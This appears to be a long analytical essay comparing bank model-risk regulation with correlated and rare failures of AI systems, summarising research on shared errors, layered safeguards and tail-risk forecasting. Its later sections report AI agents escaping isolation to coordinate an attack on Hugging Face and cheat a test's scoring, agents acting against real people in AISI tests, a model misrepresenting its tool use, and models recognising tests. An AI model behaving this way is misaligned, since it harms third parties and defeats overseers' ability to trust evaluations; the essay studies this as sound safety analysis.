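The output floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017, limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models, and so how much it can gain by underreporting risk. Regulators calculate required capital from a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the floor keeps that total from falling below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formulas. If a bank's models imply $5 billion of capital and the formulas imply $10 billion, the bank needs $7.25 billion. But the floor applies to the bank as a whole, so cautious estimates of loan risk can offset an estimate of trading risk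 that is much too low. Regulators also calibrated the standard formulas themselves, and an error in one of the weights would affect every bank.

Supervisory stress tests don't need a loss distribution either, because nobody has to say how likely the chosen scenario is. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its tests, including more disclosure of its models. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1.

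The Fed will now test banks with large trading portfolios against two market shocks each year and use whichever causes the larger loss. This reduces the risk that banks prepare for only one scenario. Starting in 2028, it will also average each bank's two latest results. If a bank's estimated losses double from one year to the next, the averaged figure will rise by only half in the first year. The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about 50%, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Governor Michael Barr dissented and warned that the rule would significantly weaken the test. Steadier requirements make planning easier for banks, but averaging also slows the response to new risk, and a slow response was one of the main faults of VaR before the crisis.

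### Guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes should examine each model critically.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation: examining a model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring its performance over time. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

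The revised guidance also tells banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods. This is model monoculture inside one bank. A bank can't see what other banks' models have in common, so only supervisors could assess this risk across the whole system.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It covers other AI models, so it applies to a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not to a language model that reads loan applications and recommends decisions. The agencies expect each bank to decide what controls the excluded systems need. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the agencies have promised to ask for public information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones, "in the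 near future".

### How the models have performed since

In the 2017 version of their study, O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaR was once again too high in the years just after the crisis. Volatility returned suddenly with the pandemic in March 2020, and exceedances rose quickly at many banks.

A sound model can fail the backtest in a month when volatility jumps. If volatility triples overnight and VaR hardly moves, losses exceed VaR on more than one day in five, or about five times in a month. That is enough to raise the capital multiplier, and the exceedances stay in the count for a year.

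Regulators responded by softening the penalty. In April 2020 the European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier it controls, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the extra capital required by new exceedances. EU legislators then allowed supervisors to disregard exceedances from 2020 and 2021 that did not come from faults in the model. There was a good case for relief, because higher requirements during a panic would have encouraged more selling. But banks can now reasonably expect the penalty to disappear whenever many of their models fail together, so they have less reason to build models that respond faster.

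Later shocks exposed a limit of stress calibration. In September 2022, forced sales by UK pension funds drove up the yields on long-dated government bonds within days, until the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. On 13 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the yield on two-year US government bonds fell more than on any day since October 1987, so a stress record beginning in 2007 contained no fall that large before that day.

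The exceedances of these years came from VaR models under the 2009 package. The main FRTB rules were not yet in force in the EU, the UK or the United States, so none of this shows how well the FRTB models perform.

### The trading-book rules in late 2026

Canada and Japan have adopted the FRTB, but most of the largest trading centres have delayed it. The European Commission (2026) says in *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* that its delays are mainly meant to keep EU banks competitive while other countries hold back.

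In the EU, the rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, after two postponements. The Commission's measures of 4 June 2026 would soften them until the end of 2029. Banks would need fewer real prices to model a risk factor, and fewer still for recently issued securities. A desk that failed the profit and loss attribution test could keep using its model. The Commission argues that desks can fail this test even when their models are sound. It also says that few banks worldwide use the new internal models so far, so data vendors have little reason to supply the missing prices. Both arguments are plausible, but the price requirement and the attribution test were the main new checks on whether a model includes the right risks.

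Any EU bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules may also apply a multiplier that offsets the increase, so the new method will hardly change how much capital it must hold. In August the European Banking Authority added that national supervisors should not prioritize enforcing the new boundary between the trading and banking books (*3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking*, 2026). The 2009 package had tried to reduce the difference in capital between the two books.

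The UK will apply the standard formula from January 2027 and the rules for internal models a year later. KPMG's *Basel 3.1* adds that regulators were still consulting in June 2026 on changes to the internal-model rules, and that the output floor will take full effect only in 2030.

The United States has no final rule. In March 2026, regulators published a new proposal that departs from the Basel text in several places. In October, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the Fed aimed to finish its capital rules by the end of the year. The March proposals would cut large banks' overall capital requirements by about 4.8%, while a 2023 plan under Barr would have raised them by about 20%.

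## Whether AI systems fail together

AI systems can share errors, just as the banks' models did before 2008. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a model that misreads 1% of scans. If the models err on different scans, a patient who goes to a second hospital will usually get the right diagnosis. If every hospital uses the same model, the patient will get the same wrong diagnosis at the second hospital, even though the error rate is still 1%.

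AI systems can fail together in three ways:

- They may have a common cause of failure, such as the same model, the same training data or the same supplier.
- One system's output may harm another. This is contagion, and it requires some connection between the systems, such as messages or shared code.
- They may respond in the same way to the same event, as when trading programs from different companies all sell on the same news.

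The remedy depends on why the systems fail together. A firm that switches suppliers escapes the first supplier's faults, but a bad message from someone else's system can still reach it. Cutting the connections between systems stops failures from spreading but doesn't fix a flaw they all share. Failures that happen because many systems respond in the same way are probably the hardest to prevent, since each system may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

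A firm may not know whether it relies on the same AI model as other firms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which large cloud providers sell general-purpose models, other companies adapt them for particular uses, and a bank or insurer buys the result. No company in the chain sees all of it. Two banks could buy fraud detection from rival vendors and still depend on the same underlying model.

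The term "algorithmic monoculture" comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In their model, firms that all hire with the same algorithm can end up with worse staff overall. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment, because a separate opinion would have corrected some of the algorithm's mistakes.

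### How often language models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, each of which tests many models on the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

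| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because people who write exams include tempting wrong answers. Two students who have never met will often choose the same one. If three wrong answers attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the students who don't know the right one, two such students choosing independently will agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 33% if they picked among the three at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so some of the agreement may come from the questions. That agreement can still do harm, since real problems have tempting wrong answers too.

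Some pairs of models share more errors than tempting wrong answers can explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. A hidden common cause seems likely, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

After allowing for differences in accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed over 13 points more often on HELM. A buyer who wants two good models that make different mistakes therefore gains little just by buying from two companies.

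Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and identical, fully confident models score 1. Take two models that are each right on 90% of questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. For two models that are right only half the time, chance agreement is 33%, so the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.85. (CAPA also uses the probability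 that each model assigns to each option, which this example leaves out.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study covers only multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to know why the trend exists.

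Both teams also studied models that grade other models, which developers increasingly use in place of human graders. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so it is worst at catching the errors it shares with the model it is grading. In one case Goel and colleagues describe, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

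A newer and much narrower test also suggests that AI systems fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

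### Average agreement and rare joint failures

An agreement rate of 60% means that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It doesn't measure how often they fail together. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions and have an agreement rate of 60%. If they miss questions independently, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they always miss the same questions, both are wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 6%.

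Failure rates for pairs of systems are also a poor guide to how often larger groups fail together, as with the three bonds in the section on tail dependence. If ten systems each fail in 1% of cases, and any two of them fail together in 0.1%, all ten might fail together in 0.1% of cases, or never.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if every model answered half of the questions incorrectly, the chance that all 37 would miss any question in the test would be less than one in ten million if their errors were independent. Some of the 160 may be due to faults in the test. On one of them, all 37 models chose the same answer, so the answer key may be wrong. But errors in the key are unlikely to account for all 160, since the models gave different wrong answers on many of them.

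In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them failed on the other 1.6%. The best model missed 9.5%, so about one in six of its errors were on questions that every other model also missed.

These are frequent failures on ordinary exam questions. As with tail dependence between losses, AI systems' failures can be much more or much less closely linked in extreme cases than in ordinary ones. Nobody has comparable data on failures that cause serious harm.

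### Three layers of safeguards

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, screens its answers with a filter, and watches its actions with a monitor. Each of these three layers fails on 1% of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together on 0.01³ of dangerous requests, or one in a million. If every request that defeats one layer also defeats the others, all three fail together on one in a hundred, and the second and third layers add no protection.

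To see what happens in between, suppose that a shared weakness disables all three layers with probability s, and that each layer otherwise fails independently with probability q. Then

P(all three fail) = s + (1 − s)·q³

The table keeps each layer's total failure rate at 1% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared weakness.

| Share of each layer's failures due to the shared weakness | All three layers fail |
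|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If a shared weakness causes 1% of each layer's failures, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely as the product of the layers' failure rates. Adding layers with the same weakness helps little. In the 10% row, a fourth layer would lower the risk of joint failure by less than 0.1%. A developer who tests each layer separately will measure a failure rate of 1% in every row, and can only tell the rows apart by testing all the layers together.

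Two safeguards can share a weakness without it being obvious. Goel and colleagues mention unlearning, a method meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but other researchers found that the two worked in much the same way. Attackers make matters worse by looking for requests that get past every safeguard. A failure rate measured on ordinary dangerous requests may be far lower than the rate on requests designed to do this.

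### Theory and simulation in finance

Finance has the most developed theory of how AI systems might fail together, though most of its results come from models and simulations. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, consider traders who must decide whether to stay in a market or run, for example by selling their holdings. The market's resilience θ is the share of traders who can run without causing a crisis. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. An AI trader that decides to run always gets out in time, but a human succeeds only with probability p. If a share μ of the traders are AI systems, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below

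θ* = (c/b)·[(1 − μ)·p + μ]

Suppose that staying in the market costs 40% of what it pays, and that human traders who run get out half the time, while AI systems always do. The market collapses if the share of traders running that it can withstand is below a threshold. That threshold is 20% (0.4 × 0.5) if all the traders are human, 30% if half are AI systems, and 40% if all are. A market that can withstand a run by 35% of its traders is therefore safe with only humans but collapses with only AI systems. Faster traders do more damage to those who stay, which gives everyone a stronger reason to run early.

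In the model, AI traders also judge the state of the market more accurately. This doesn't move the threshold, but it means that every trader runs below it and none run above it. AI traders may also rely on the same data. If they give a shared signal enough weight relative to their own information, the same market can stay calm or suffer a run, depending on what each trader expects the others to do.

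AI can steady a market through small shocks, because fewer traders sell without good reason, but it can also make a large shock worse. Danielsson and Uthemann draw the same conclusion, but they have not fitted the model to data, so it can't show which effect is larger. The effect of speed depends entirely on how slow the existing traders are. In markets where ordinary computer programs already do most of the trading, replacing them with AI may change little.

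In 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by its scientific advisers. The report lists the use of similar models and dependence on a few providers among the ways AI could worsen the system's existing weaknesses. It sorts and explains the risks but doesn't measure them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) try to quantify how much AI-driven investing could increase extreme losses. In their theory, investors who use AI share some of their errors and retrain on prices that their own trades have moved. This multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), where r rises with the share of investors who use AI, the similarity of their signals and the strength of the feedback. Using the holdings of 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024,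 they estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

Nobody has observed these extra losses, and the inputs are poorly supported. Meng and Chen infer from how similar holdings have become that about 70% of institutions are AI-driven, but holdings also converge when more money follows the same index. The evidence in Kikuchi's *The Innovation Tax* (2026) is even weaker. He concludes that US banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled" from the fact that a bank's profits tend to be higher when similar banks mention generative AI in their filings. But banks may be learning from each other, and the study doesn't measure joint failures.

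*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, simulates an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself for a firm's customers. The expected loss depends on three factors: how likely a harmful action is, how severe the harm is, and how much the action can reach. The paper assumes that attackers target 3% of sessions and that an attack raises all three factors at once. Multiplying the factors' averages, as if the factors were independent, gives an expected loss of $838 a session. The simulation gives $1,775, or 2.12 times as much, and attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

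This is wrong-way risk inside a single agent. The 2.12 says nothing about whether different agents fail together. For that, Nagaraj and Lee ran a separate simulation of a fleet of agents and calculated the buffer needed to cover losses at the 99% level:

| Fleet | Buffer per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 |

Sharing a model makes the fleet's buffer about five times as large as it would be if the agents failed independently. The buffer per agent still falls by about two-thirds, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they say that such a fleet gets essentially no benefit from diversification.

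Nagaraj and Lee link the agents with the method Vasicek used for loan pools, and set the correlation at 0.55. By Vasicek's formula, attackers would hit more than 20% of a very large fleet at once about 1 time in 26. Nagaraj and Lee chose their values for illustration, so the simulation shows what follows if agents are this closely linked. Finding out whether they are would require measuring real agents.

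### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gave records of the incident to two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

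All three kinds of joint failure seem to have played a part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that most of the agents' activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, so the agents probably shared a disposition to act this way. They were also responding to the same test, and the most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how its scoring worked so that they could cheat. The messages between them mattered too. One agent worked out how to get at Hugging Face's data, and within hours hundreds of others were using its method.

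Contagion of this kind can make a test of a single agent badly misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of devising such an attack alone. Among 1,200 isolated agents, we would expect about one attacker. If the others can read what it has found, the number of attackers depends mainly on how many copy it, which a test of isolated agents doesn't measure. The assumption of isolation had also been wrong for some time. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

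The incident can't show how much of the attack came from the shared model and how much from the messages, because nobody ran the same agents without the message board. About 500 agents didn't join, so even copies of one model in similar situations did not all behave alike. The outside investigation was brief, covered mainly one week, and relied on records from OpenAI. The incident is still the clearest documented case of hundreds of AI agents doing serious harm together, and it is much better evidence for contagion than any of the financial models.

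### Competition, varied models and human checks

Competition is one good reason to expect AI failures to be less correlated than the worst cases suggest. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Raghavan in which a company can gain by using a different AI model from its rivals, even a less accurate one. This is plausible wherever copying others destroys the profit, as in trading. But the funds that lost money together in August 2007 had the same incentive and still ended up with similar positions.

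Competition can also push companies toward the same few models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants with real résumés. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five leading developers. Models picked at random were more varied but less accurate, and the firms that used them did worse.

Using a mix of models made applicants less likely to be shut out entirely. Suppose that 20 firms with the same job opening each interview the top quarter of applicants. If they all use one model, they all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. When firms in the simulation used a random mix of models, the figure was around 20%. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, it would be 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would turn down. A shared model also benefits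 the applicants it favours, since they get more offers and can take the job they like best.

Better models may fail together less often even as their remaining errors become more alike. If two models each miss 30% of questions independently, both are wrong on 9%. If two better models each miss 5%, and always the same questions, both are wrong on 5%. Fewer joint failures help in everyday use, but a second model won't catch the errors that remain.

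Human reviewers are the most obvious safeguard that makes different errors from AI systems. In the 10% row of the safeguards table, a reviewer who independently caught nine in ten of the remaining failures would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which no number of extra layers with the same weakness could do. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that human review will last in finance, because people can't supervise decisions made at machine speed and a firm that removes the reviewers gains an advantage over firms that don't. Reed and colleagues add that reviewers who are nominally in charge may come to approve whatever the AI suggests. Both objections are strongest for fast, routine decisions. A hospital or a court has more time, and less to gain from saving a few minutes.

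It is hard to say how well these protections work in practice, because hardly anyone checks. New York City requires companies to audit the algorithms they use for hiring, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms use the same one. They suggest that leaderboards should routinely report how similar different models' errors are. This would take little extra work, since a leaderboard already has every model's answers to the same questions, but it would cover only the kinds of failure that those questions can reveal.

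## Estimating rare AI failures from tests and short records

A bank can check its VaR forecast against a new result every trading day, but a developer about to release an AI system has only test results, which may not include the worst failures. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a dangerous action. If each run has an independent probability p of a dangerous action, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. If p were higher, the developer would see at least one dangerous action more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. For n runs without a dangerous action, the bound is roughly 3/n.

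Whether an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is low enough depends on how much people use the system. At a million uses a day, a system within that bound could fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million test runs without a failure.

### Test runs that fail together

Test runs usually come in groups. A developer might write ten tasks and run each one 100 times, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has m runs and any two runs in a group have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

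n/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 runs in groups of 100 and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample is about 92 and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. Running the same ten tasks more often hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 100. The developer needs more tasks.

The 3.3% bound is approximate because the exact value depends on how failures cluster. If some tasks share a flaw and the rest have none, the bound is about 3.4%. If failure rates vary more smoothly across tasks, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, it is about 1.3%. The developer can't tell from a clean record which pattern is right, or even what ρ is, because every run had the same result. They have to estimate ρ from other tests in which some runs failed.

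In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations during its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. AISI explains that they were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

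The overall failure rate of 10 in 122 runs, or 8%, doesn't describe any of the seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nine of the failures in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the other in 35. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 7% for the five together, even if we treat the runs as independent. Some of the failures may also share a cause in the test itself. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope.

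### Replaying real conversations

A failure rate from tests applies to deployment only if the test inputs resemble what users will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to make test inputs more like real ones. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates of misbehaviour in the two sets.

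Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, though, an even simpler forecast did about as well. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. The previous model's rate is a good forecast when little changes, but where the rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories.

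The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, some of which they could fix. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

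This method provides good evidence about fairly common misbehaviour in chat. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

### Forecasting the worst query

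A developer has to extrapolate to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by replacing the yes-or-no result for each query with a probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The paper uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero for every query in a test even if the behaviour never appeared.

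The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
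5. Extend the line to the deployment's size, to find the score that one query in a million would exceed, for example.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is exponential. In the generalised Pareto formula for bank losses, this means setting the shape parameter ξ to 0 instead of estimating it.

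Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. With these invented figures, ln p shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the pattern gives the last three rows:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
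| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores, however. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 1 in 3,000, the last row would be about 1 in 5. (Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.)

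Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave larger errors and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

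The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. These errors are less alarming than they sound, because many of the probabilities were tiny and the average difference between forecast and outcome was always below two percentage points. But the method can still be badly wrong about how rare a failure is.

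The forecasts also depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same source, as they did in the experiments. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a large deployment may receive billions.

### What later tests of the forecasts found

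Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the same forecast to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The prompts were ones marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Jones and colleagues had overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it, and Schwarzer and Niekum can explain both kinds of error. Random error in the highest test scores tends to raise the forecast. If the test lacks a rare kind of query, the forecast is lower because the line describes only the other queries. In one of their experiments, unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 contained about three on average. Analysts of US mortgages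 had the same problem before 2007, because their data contained no nationwide fall in house prices.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining a model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, which used small models, retraining cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But the method can also make a model more dangerous. In one trial without the usual safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

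Another weakness of the original experiments is that most of them used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much testing a single answer can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

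To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version:

estimated probability = average of [original probability ÷ unsafe version's probability], counting harmless answers as zero

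If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of that size from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

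Angell and colleagues also asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer who tests one wording of each request may therefore learn very little about other wordings.

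They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they appear to have split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group would have had similar requests in the first. The result suggests that the method can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

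*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare failure using only a model's answers, not its weights. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce a fairly long answer, a tenth of those a longer one, a tenth of those a longer one still, and a fifth of those an answer long enough to count as a failure. The probability of failure is then 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. At each stage, the researchers look for new prompts by varying the ones that got that far, so they don't have to try 5,000 prompts to see one failure.

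Eshra and colleagues tested only for excessively long and repetitive answers, and used a mathematical rule to generate the prompts. Their estimates varied substantially when they changed the rule, so they warn against reading the results as failure rates in actual use. More efficient sampling makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to the prompts the researcher chose.

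### Old tests of new models

A developer can repeat a test on each new model, but a record of past failures mixes models with very different abilities. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Using only data since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days.

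The length grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster rate. Choosing between the two rates involves the same trade-off as choosing a data window for VaR. More data on the best models would help, but METR's tasks no longer measure the longest task lengths reliably.

The trend doesn't directly predict how failure rates will change. Newer models may make fewer mistakes at each step, but they also take more steps. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, a task of 10 steps has a 0.1% chance of including one, and a task of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance. A version of the Lucas critique applies here, because users who see that an agent can handle long tasks will give it more of them, so its failure rate can rise even if its behaviour at each step stays the same.

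Careful experiments are especially likely to be out of date. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Such a trial is better evidence than a biology quiz because it measures what people manage to do. But this one tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones before the results came out. Banks had a similar delay with data on mortgage defaults.

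The AISI incident shows how a risk judgement can remain in use after the models it was based on have been replaced. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that instruction had not clearly been necessary before.

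Old queries are a problem as well as old models. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for ordinary chat, but, as they caution, it doesn't show that old conversations would help predict how a model behaves with new tools.

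### Models that can recognise a test

A failure rate measured in tests can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions.

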